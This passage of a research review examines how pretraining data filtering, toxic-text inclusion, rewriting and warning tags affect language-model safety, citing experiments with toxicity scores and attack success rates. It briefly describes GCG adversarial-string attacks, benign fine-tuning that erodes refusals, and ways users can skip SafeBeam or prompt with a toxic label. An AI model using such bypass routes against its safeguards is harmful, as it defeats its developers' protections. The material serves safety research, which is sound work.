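### Junk posts and reasoning

Useless text does not always make a model worse. In experiments reported in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), models trained with added random noise predicted text from arXiv and Wikipedia better than a model trained on clean data. Unlike random noise, however, spam has a style to imitate. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes the noisier part of FineWeb as richer in templated listings, repetitive boilerplate and fragments that resemble advertisements, and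 a model could learn to write like that.

The most direct test of how junk text affects safety is the "brain rot" experiment by Xing and colleagues. They took four post-trained models, trained them further on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter posts, and then trained each on 5,000 general instruction-following examples.

The study used two definitions of junk. The engagement definition was based on a post's length and popularity, regardless of its content. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled each post, with instructions to count conspiracy theories, clickbait, superficial lifestyle content and spam-like repetition or promotion as junk. Human annotators checked a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 76% of them.

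The table shows risk scores, not attack success rates, for answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated each answer, and higher scores are worse.

| Model | No posts | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Quality: control | Quality: junk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
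| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Under the engagement definition, junk raised the risk score by an average of 12 points compared with the control posts, though the effect on Qwen2.5 7B was close to zero. Under the quality definition, the average difference was only 1 point, and one model became safer. The quality definition is much closer to what a web developer means by spam, because a short joke with 10,000 likes isn't spam, and few people like or repost a page of hotel keywords.

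Much of the damage to Llama 3 also occurred without any junk. Further training on the same amount of ordinary C4 text raised its risk score from 61.4 to 75.2, about half the increase that junk caused. Randomly chosen tweets raised it to 83.1. Xing and colleagues point out that even harmless additional training can weaken a model's refusals. These models had no new safety training to restore their refusals.

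The amount of junk also mattered. Llama 3's risk score was 68.6 when engagement junk made up 20% of the posts, almost the same as with none, but 89.0 when junk made up half. Continued training on a small set of tweets is very different from pretraining, but this result gives little reason to think that 2.2% spam in a corpus makes a model more compliant.

Training on junk harmed reasoning. On school science questions meant to be answered step by step, Llama 3's accuracy was 57.2% after training on engagement junk and 72.1% after training on the control posts. In about three quarters of its wrong answers, the model skipped the reasoning altogether.

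Another experiment suggests that the model's safety did not decline because of its lack of reasoning. Xing and colleagues tested the two parts of the engagement definition separately on Llama 3.

| Comparison | Change in science accuracy | Change in risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short posts instead of long ones | −10.0 | +28.6 |
| Popular posts instead of unpopular ones | −16.6 | +6.4 |

Training on popular posts damaged reasoning more than training on very short texts did, but it damaged safety much less. Weaker reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss of safety, which seems to come mostly from training on very short texts, for reasons the experiment doesn't explain. The junk posts were also somewhat more toxic and insulting than the control posts.

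The paper's claims about personality need similar caution. Llama 3 scored 75.7 for psychopathy on a multiple-choice test after engagement junk, compared with 39.7 after the control posts and 2.2 with no posts. But it scored 29.4 after an equal mix of junk and control posts, lower than after the control posts alone, and Qwen2.5 7B scored below 3 in every condition.

Xing and colleagues report that the harm is hard to undo. After training on 50,000 instruction examples, ten times the usual number, Llama 3's risk score was still 17.4 points worse than the baseline. But those examples were general, so the result does not show that proper safety training would fail. The researchers call their work a pilot study and limit its findings to Twitter. No other group seems to have replicated or disputed the findings yet.

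### What goes missing with legal notices

Terms of service and privacy policies, unlike statutes and court opinions, do not set out the law or explain how a judge applied it to particular facts. Removing a shop's privacy policy therefore does not remove any law from the corpus, and a model probably learns little from the thousandth copy of the same template.

Repeated copies of boilerplate, such as apps' terms of service, may teach a model which clauses are normal. Someone who asks an assistant whether an app's terms are unusual needs an answer based on many other apps' terms. Deduplication keeps an example of each template but discards the evidence of how common it is. An assistant that overlooks a clause allowing a company to sell medical data could harm its user without writing anything toxic or complying with a harmful request.

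The experiments on data mixing don't show whether removing legal notices makes a model worse at reading contracts. The mixture that Wettig and colleagues tuned for two benchmarks dropped most legal notices and still raised average accuracy, but none of their tests required interpreting a contract or privacy policy. The model still saw about 29 million tokens of legal notices in a run of 29 billion. A model might also learn to read contracts well enough from other formal prose. Longpre and colleagues tested leaving out legal sources, but their test involved no boilerplate.

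Removing boilerplate can also remove the credit to a text's author. Lee and colleagues note that many documents repeat the same attribution, so a filter that deletes repeated passages may delete it and keep the content. They did not measure how often this happens.

Statutes and opinions would be a greater loss, because they contain the law itself and the reasoning behind decisions. But opinions name real people and describe what happened to them. Wei and colleagues could extract personal details from the court cases they inserted as well as from the invented biographies. A developer who wants a model to know case law therefore has a reason to keep opinions but mask the names in them.

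### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have removed only spam, or only legal notices, and then measured safety. Wettig and colleagues' tuned mixture contains almost no spam or legal notices, but it also changes the share of nearly everything else, and they tested only accuracy.

Their labelled corpus would make a proper comparison fairly cheap. One set of models would train on a random sample of 29 billion tokens, a second on a sample of the same size without spam, and a third on one without legal notices. New pages from the other formats, in their usual proportions, would replace the removed text. All the models would then get the same post-training, including safety examples. Each version would need several pretraining runs to separate the effect of the text from chance differences between runs. The tests would have to cover toxic generation, compliance with harmful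 requests, leaks of personal data, and how well the models read unfamiliar contracts.

Removing 2.2% of the text may have too small an effect to detect, so the experiment should also include models trained on extra spam. The corpus contains 4.4 billion tokens of spam and advertising, enough to make up 15% of a training run without repeating a page. If that much spam left safety unchanged, removing the usual 2.2% would be unlikely to improve it. But the result would apply only to spam that passed the first filters, and the keyword pages those filters discard might have a different effect.

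## Does removing toxic and adult text make the finished model safer?

A base model imitates its training text, so one trained on less abusive text should produce less of it. The effect on the finished assistant is harder to predict because post-training also reduces abuse, and it might work better or worse on a model trained on little abusive text.

### Toxicity filters and base models

Longpre and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question alongside their work on quality filters. They used Perspective to score every document in C4 and the Pile for toxicity from 0 to 1, then removed those above a threshold. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95 (the mildest) to 0.3 (the strictest), and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. They trained one model on each resulting dataset.

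The table shows the results for C4 on the same tests used for the quality filters. The last three columns are percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
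| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Toxicity filters gave much more regular results than quality filters. Toxic generation fell further at each stricter threshold from 0.9 down, and the same happened on the Pile, where the strictest filter reduced it by 31%. Although there was only one model per threshold, the trend is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in both corpora.

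The mildest filter removed the 2% of C4 with the highest toxicity scores and had no effect on what the model wrote. A developer who deletes only the most flagrant pages may therefore gain very little. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for 55% of the toxic openings. The model continued each opening 25 times, so even a low rate of toxic continuations can produce this figure. If all openings were equally risky, that rate would be about 3%.

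One weakness of the experiment is that it used Perspective both to filter the training text and to measure the toxicity of the models' output. The models may have learned to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including its mistakes, rather than abuse in general. C4's list of obscene words offers a partial check because it doesn't rely on Perspective. When Longpre and colleagues applied the list to both corpora, toxic generation fell by 26% on C4 and 28% on the Pile. However, the list removed 21% of C4 to get about the same reduction that Perspective got by removing 14%.

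The models' ability to recognise toxic text also declined more on some tests than on others. Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text before testing it. With the strictest filter, the score on machine-written statements about minorities fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, but the score on the hardest round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A model trained on heavily filtered text can apparently still learn to spot obvious abuse from a few thousand labels, but has more trouble with disguised abuse.

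Longpre and colleagues advise developers to put a model's ability to recognize toxic text ahead of reducing toxic generation during pretraining, because later training can do the latter. The inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text, gave the best recognition on every test.

More recent work supports the case for removal. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each token of training text contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the worst tokens during training while keeping the rest of the page. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model and up to three times compared with standard alignment methods. These are best cases, but they suggest that a developer could get much of the benefit of a strict filter without discarding 39% of the text.

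### Does the loss of text explain the loss of accuracy?

Average question-answering scores fell by 2.0% when the filter kept 76% of C4 and by 2.7% when it kept 61%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data could alone explain the drop. All their models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller corpus saw the same pages more often.

The size of the corpus can't fully explain how toxicity filtering affected accuracy. One quality filter raised accuracy by 1.2% even though it kept 73% of C4, slightly less than the toxicity filter that kept 76%. The inverse toxicity filter, which removed the least toxic pages, also raised accuracy. But these comparisons don't show that toxic text is useful in itself, because each filter removes a different kind of page. The pages with the lowest toxicity scores, for example, might include a lot of dull product listings.

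A better control is to remove the same amount of non-toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with very small models from BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 100 million words. About 3.4% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences substantially reduced the models' social bias and slightly reduced their performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance by about the same amount but did not reduce bias as much.

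In that experiment, then, the drawback of filtering came from training on less text, and the benefit came from removing toxic text. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the organisers have since released a detoxified corpus because models trained on the old one had produced hate speech in conversations. A developer with a large web crawl could avoid the drawback by replacing the deleted pages with new ones. It is uncertain whether the result holds for Longpre and colleagues' models, which are much larger, or for their strictest filter, which removed a share of the text more than ten times as large.

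### The case for keeping some toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues) argues that developers should judge pretraining text by the model they get after post-training. It suggests that a model needs toxic examples to form a clear internal representation of toxicity, and that a model with a clearer representation is easier to correct.

Preference training is a form of post-training that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises evidence that this training leaves the internal components that produce toxic text in place and teaches the model to bypass them. If the model will keep some representation of toxicity anyway, it may be better for that representation to be precise.

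Li and colleagues define precision using geometry. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Moving the activations along the "toxic" direction makes toxic output more likely. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. For instance, if the direction for toxicity is close to the one for informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity also makes it more formal.

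The entanglement of a concept i is its overlap with whichever other concept is closest to it:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles. The absolute value counts opposite directions as entangled too, since reducing one concept increases the other.

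Suppose a model represents three concepts in only two dimensions. If their directions lie on lines 60° apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines move to 30° apart, leaving the third 75° from both, the third concept's entanglement falls to 0.26 and the other two rise to 0.87. The third concept becomes easier to adjust separately, while the other two become harder.

Li and colleagues tested whether the amount of data affects entanglement by training tiny four-dimensional models on artificial sequences from three random processes. Each process had four patterns, for a total of 12 features. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of at least √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. When one process supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about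 0.8 as that process's share of the data grew.

### Training on 4chan

The researchers then trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models for each mixture.

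The experiment used C4 as its clean text, although Mendu and colleagues classified about 2% of C4's pages as toxic. It therefore compares a small amount of toxic text with a large amount.

Adding 4chan text hardly changed the models' general ability. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so we can't conclude much about larger models from this test. The models got steadily better at identifying toxic statements with more 4chan text, in line with the results of Longpre and colleagues.

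To steer a model, Li and colleagues first had to find the toxic direction in its activations. They recorded activations from each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, for 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate toxic from harmless statements with a flat boundary through the space of activations. The toxic direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

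They then chose 30 heads with accurate probes and shifted their activations while the model wrote. In simplified form,

new activation = old activation − strength × toxic direction.

They used steering strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they called weak, medium and strong. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can turn it up, down or off at any time.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores come from Toxigen, a set of passages about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much a treatment damages the model's general ability.

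| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
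| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, as supporters of removal would expect, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering reduced its toxicity score to 16.25, lower than the clean model's score under strong steering, and did much less damage to its predictions than strong steering did.

The advantage was 11 points for preference training but only 1.65 points for supervised fine-tuning, which is small enough to be chance. Both methods used general-purpose data with no special emphasis on safety.

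The benefit did not keep growing with the amount of 4chan text. Steering worked best at 10%, while preference training and fine-tuning worked about equally well at 10% and 15%. At 20%, toxicity after preference training rose back to 29.34, still below the clean model's 38.86. Li and colleagues describe 25% as exaggerated and say developers should find the right amount by experiment.

Even 10% may be impractical for a large model, because a corpus of ten trillion tokens would need a trillion tokens of abusive forum posts. A much smaller share might be enough at that scale if the number of examples matters rather than their share, but the experiment can't show this.

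### Weaknesses of the 4chan result

The models with the lowest toxicity scores had also become worse at predicting text. Under strong steering, the 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is roughly like going from choosing among 14 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 25. The model may write fewer insults partly because it writes less coherently.

However, the damage doesn't account for the main result. With medium steering, the 4chan model had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering (2.85 versus 2.88) but less than half the toxicity (8.19 versus 19.82).

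The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests to the clean model and 82% to the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered those rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The 15-request difference between the steered models could easily be chance, and it occurred at the steering strength that did the most damage. The steered models also had no refusal training, so the test does not show how a finished assistant would respond.

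Steering also helped less on Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of unfinished web passages. Weak steering gave the 4chan model an advantage of 4.7 points there, compared with 20 on Toxigen. One possible reason is that the researchers fitted their probes to Toxigen statements, so the direction they found may be specific to that kind of abuse. But the 4chan model's advantage after preference training also appeared on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scored 13.02 and the clean model scored 29.67.

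The proposed mechanism has less support than the result. Li and colleagues measured entanglement in the tiny models but not in Olmo-1B. In Olmo-1B, training with 25% 4chan text raised average probe accuracy by about one percentage point and increased the number of attention heads with especially accurate probes. This fits the theory but doesn't show that toxicity became less entangled, because a concept can be easy to detect and still overlap with others.

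They also did not control for the kind of text. 4chan posts are informal and argumentative as well as abusive, and C4 contains relatively little writing like that. A model trained on 10% polite forum posts might also have become easier to steer. The BabyLM researchers handled a similar problem by removing non-toxic sentences, and the equivalent control here would be to add non-toxic posts.

Finally, all the toxicity scores for generated text came from Perspective, which has changed over time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes an earlier test that rescored the Real Toxicity Prompts collection with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models.

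This matters less for comparisons within one paper, where the researchers scored all the models at about the same time, but it makes direct comparisons between Longpre and colleagues' percentages and Li and colleagues' scores unreliable. Google is also closing Perspective API. According to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its last day is December 31, 2026, after which it will be impossible to repeat either experiment exactly. A new experiment could use several open classifiers and human raters, which would be a better test.

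### Tests after safety training

No independent group seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment. The closest evidence comes from models that were trained only on text a classifier had labeled safe and then given normal safety training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored pretraining documents for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the raw text and another on only the documents that scored 0. They then gave both models post-training that included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this post-training, all the models they tested had attack success rates near zero.

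The difference appeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems. Such training often weakens refusals, even though the problems contain nothing harmful. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model trained on raw text and 43.8% of the time against the one trained only on safe text. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

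The conclusion is stronger than a five-point gap can support. Maini and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so the gap could be due to chance differences between runs, like those Chang and colleagues measured. Their filter also removed everything that scored 1 or more, which probably included many news reports, histories and medical pages that an ordinary toxicity filter would keep. Still, the result counts against the simple case for removal, under which filtering should clearly improve safety.

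In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared four models and found that the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The other three had also trained on rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals. Filtering alone was therefore less safe than filtering combined with these additions, but without an unfiltered model, the study doesn't test whether filtering alone is safer than no filtering, as the earlier work did.

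*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering gives lasting protection against some technical knowledge, but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. An insult needs no special knowledge, so a model can compose one from ordinary words even if a filter has removed most examples.

The experiments on toxicity filters, 4chan text and safe-only training all used models with fewer than two billion parameters, so they can't show whether filtering makes a large commercial assistant safer. They do suggest that developers should choose a filter according to how people will use the model. A toxicity filter helps a base model that people use directly, because no later training will correct the model's behavior. For an assistant with thorough post-training, the benefit of a strict filter is unproven, and the filter makes the model worse at recognizing toxic text, which matters especially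 if the assistant will also moderate content.

### Adult text on its own

None of these experiments tests the effect of removing pornography alone. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes sexually explicit language, so Longpre and colleagues' filters removed abusive and sexual text together. In C4, the documents with high toxicity scores were 4.6 times as sexually explicit as average. Li and colleagues added text from a political forum, which is a poor proxy for erotica.

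Developers remove adult text from pretraining data. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model for business customers, describes blocking sites known for sexual content or child sexual exploitation, then using a classifier to remove low-quality pages, including sexual ones. The report describes this filtering as part of the company's safety work but doesn't measure its effect. Developers also have a legal reason to remove child sexual abuse material, whether or not doing so changes a model's behaviour.

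Removing other adult text could make a model safer or less safe. A model trained without it has fewer sexual scenes to imitate and may be less likely to produce one unprompted. But a model used for moderation needs to distinguish flirtation from harassment, and an assistant may need to notice when an adult is grooming a child. If models learn to recognize sexual content the same way they learn to recognize toxicity, a strict filter would make both tasks harder. Someone could test this by training models on data that differs only in the pages with WebOrganizer's Adult label, then giving every model the same post-training.

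The best evidence on sexual content comes from image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. The developers trained the first versions on lightly filtered web images, including pornography, then filtered sexual images out of the data for version 2. People who wanted to make sexual images found version 2 unhelpful, and CivitAI, a site where users share models and images, had much less sexual material for it. This is an association, and changes in the model's design or users' tastes may also have contributed.

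### A controlled test with images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly by training versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on about eight million images each, varying the share of unsafe images. These included violence and self-harm as well as sexual content. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to produce unsafe images, and used a classifier to assess the results.

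| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering lowered unsafe output without measurably reducing image quality. The first few per cent of unsafe images caused most of the harm, so a filter that reduces their share from 9.6% to 5% achieves very little. Similarly, removing only the worst pages with Longpre and colleagues' text filters made no difference.

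Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly to filtering. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images in the original corpus and accounted for 1.8 of the 4.1 points of extra unsafe output, while weapons and drugs made up 37.5% and accounted for only 0.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with the amount of unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but that context determines whether a scene is hateful. If something similar is true of text, filtering might reduce explicit descriptions more than harassment, but no one has tested this on text.

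An image model still produced unsafe images in response to 16.6% of the prompts after its training data had been filtered to remove them. Removing every training image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the figure only to 13.6%, so images the filter missed are not the main reason. The researchers think the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to avoid unsafe concepts reduced the figure more, to 9.6%.

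Ordinary prompts led to unsafe images about 1% of the time at every level of contamination, so the filter mattered only when someone was trying to get an unsafe image. In the base language models that Longpre and colleagues tested, by contrast, the strictest filter more than halved the share of non-toxic openings that led to a toxic continuation.

Friedrich and colleagues then trained each model further on a small collection of attractive photographs and artwork that the four classifiers considered safe. Unsafe output rose for every model, and it rose most for the cleanest of the models trained on eight million images, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The gap between that model and the one trained on 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The filtered image model was still safer, whereas Maini and colleagues' filtered language model ended up slightly less safe than its unfiltered counterpart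 after similar harmless training. Friedrich and colleagues did not test steering or preference training, so their results don't show whether an image model trained on more unsafe images would also be easier to correct.

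## Can harmful pages be rewritten or labelled instead of removed?

Instead of deleting a harmful page, a developer can use a language model to rewrite it, keeping the facts and removing the encouragement to do harm. The developer can also keep the original wording and attach a warning. In both cases the trained model still learns about the subject, which deletion prevents. Maini and colleagues, whose filtered model was slightly less safe than their unfiltered one, combined these options to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

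### The recipe

Maini and colleagues first gave every document in a 600-billion-token corpus a harm score from 0 to 5. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages and trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these labels. They also had an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, score pages using the same instructions. Each page received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores, which misses fewer harmful pages but flags more harmless ones.

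Llama 3.1 8B rewrites pages that score 1 to 3. It follows one of 12 prompts, which ask for formats such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The rewritten page has to explain why the subject is sensitive, and each of its sentences should be safe even when read alone. This step produced more than 100 billion tokens.

Pages that score 4 or 5 become conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Llama then turns these conversations into short educational articles, which Maini and colleagues call moral education data.

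The last step adds a warning tag, a special token, to text that the scorers flagged. The tag appears at about 5% of positions in that text, chosen at random, and never appears in safe training text.

The table shows what each treatment might do to an invented blog post about an office prank. A real page would get only the treatments that match its score.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
| --- | --- |
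| None | Want a laugh at work? Swap the sugar for salt before the morning coffee. They look the same in a jar, so nobody notices until the first sip. |
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Rewriting | Salt and sugar look the same in a jar, so some people swap them as a joke. The joke wastes coffee, and it is unkind to a colleague who has to avoid salt. |
| Refusal dialogue | An office worker asks how to get colleagues to drink salty coffee. The assistant declines, explains that people should know what they are drinking, and suggests a funny sign for the coffee machine. |
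| Educational page | A good prank is one that the victim also enjoys. Changing someone's food without telling them breaks their trust, even if it does no lasting harm. |
| Tag | Want a laugh at work? Swap the (warning) sugar for salt before the morning coffee. They look the same in a jar, so nobody (warning) notices until the first sip. |

The tag is useful later because the model learns to predict it like any other token. A well-trained model should give it a probability of roughly

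P(tag comes next) = 0.05 × P(this text is flagged).

The probability of the tag can therefore be used to detect harm. A search procedure called SafeBeam does this while the model writes. It keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens. It then checks how probable the tag is after each extension, discards the half where the tag is most probable, and continues with the most fluent of the rest. Because it always keeps half the candidates, it can still produce a harmful answer if all of them are harmful.

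### What each step added

Maini and colleagues added the treatments one at a time. They tested each model the same way as the raw and filtered models, after post-training and a little further training on school mathematics. The benchmark column shows average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
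| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus educational pages | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | not given |

The full recipe cut the attack success rate from 43.8% with filtering alone to 8.3%, with no loss on the reported benchmarks. This drop is much too large to dismiss, unlike the five-point gap between raw and filtered text.

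The individual steps are harder to rank. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their chart shows it had the smallest of the three kinds of added text, at 2.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The paper's running text gives one of the underlying figures as 20.0% instead of 23.0%, which would make the gain 5.1 points, still the smallest. The order of the steps also matters, because the educational pages were added last and repeat lessons from the refusal dialogues.

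Almost half of the improvement over raw text comes from SafeBeam, which isn't part of the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can generate text without SafeBeam, which raises the attack success rate to about 23%.

The effect of the mathematics training is clearer when the three stages are side by side.

| Model | Base model | After post-training | After mathematics training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
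| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three models look safe after post-training, so a developer who tested only at that point would see no benefit from the recipe. After the mathematics training, each model's rate returns most of the way to its base-model level. The rise from 0.7% to 23.0% is large, although Maini and colleagues call the increase for their models marginal. Post-training appears to have hidden the differences between the base models, which a little harmless training then exposed again.

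Tags seem to work much better when pretraining includes them. A standard model trained with tags only in post-training had an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics training.

These ablations don't include a standard model that got all the refusal dialogues during post-training. Such a model might improve as much, because the dialogues closely resemble what the tests measure. Without that control, the results can't separate the benefit of putting the dialogues in pretraining from the benefit of having more of them.

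### When to start

Sam and colleagues tested whether the timing matters. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, they used only safe pages.

They measured attack success at the same three stages as the earlier study. They also searched for adversarial strings with GCG, checked how often each model refused harmless requests, and trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to see how well these separated safe from harmful text.

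The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model generated its answers. After training on school mathematics, the models that used ordinary sampling were safest when the material was introduced 20% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam, the safest model was the one that had the material from the beginning, which also had the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which builds up over the whole of pretraining, while a model may learn refusals better after it has learned the language and something about the world.

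The GCG results follow a different pattern. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the adversarial strings better than the one that started at the beginning. Timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

A later start also means less safety material in total, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that more material did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount can't explain everything. But chance would also produce an irregular pattern. Their error bars for attack success cover repeated sampling from the same model, not differences between pretraining runs, so the preference for starting at 20% rather than 0% is tentative.

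Benchmark scores give mixed evidence on whether rewriting keeps facts that deletion loses, so the question is still open. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model that had rewritten pages from the start got 12.7% right, compared with 10.0% for the model that started on them at 20% and about 6% for the other two. But in the ablations by Maini and colleagues, adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered the score on the same test from 34.6% to 33.0%.

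### Earlier experiments with labels

Labelling harmful text is an older idea than this recipe. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with the toxicity classifier Detoxify and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. To get polite text, they started the model's output with the "good" marker. The marker works like a label that names a text's source, except that it describes the text itself.

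The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was usually the second-best of the five methods tested, but it did more damage to general ability in two of the three tasks, avoiding personal data and writing tidy Python code.

Korbak and colleagues also tried adding labels only after the first half or the first 90% of the tokens, with ordinary pretraining until then, but neither version worked as well as labelling from the start. This agrees with the SafeBeam result that a model that relies on labels when it generates text should be trained on them early. Starting early seems to matter less for examples of good behaviour, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them near the end.

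The labels made the models harder to attack but not secure. An automated attacker improved its prompts over ten rounds, and toxicity was still rising at the end. As with Perspective in the filtering experiments, the same classifier supplied both the labels and the final scores.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labelled passages in plain English. They scored the passages for toxicity with Perspective, then added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." to the start of most of the clearly harmless ones and the opposite label to most of the toxic ones. A second version used only the numerical toxicity score as the label.

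When the prompt began with the harmless label, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 61%, averaged over models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones reduced that chance by only 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%, so the advantage of labelling did not shrink with model size. Nearly all of that advantage depended on including the label in the prompt.

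Users can choose the wrong label, as they can with labels that name a source, and Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the toxic label produces toxic text. A company can control the start of every prompt when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when users download the model and run it themselves.

### Reading without imitating

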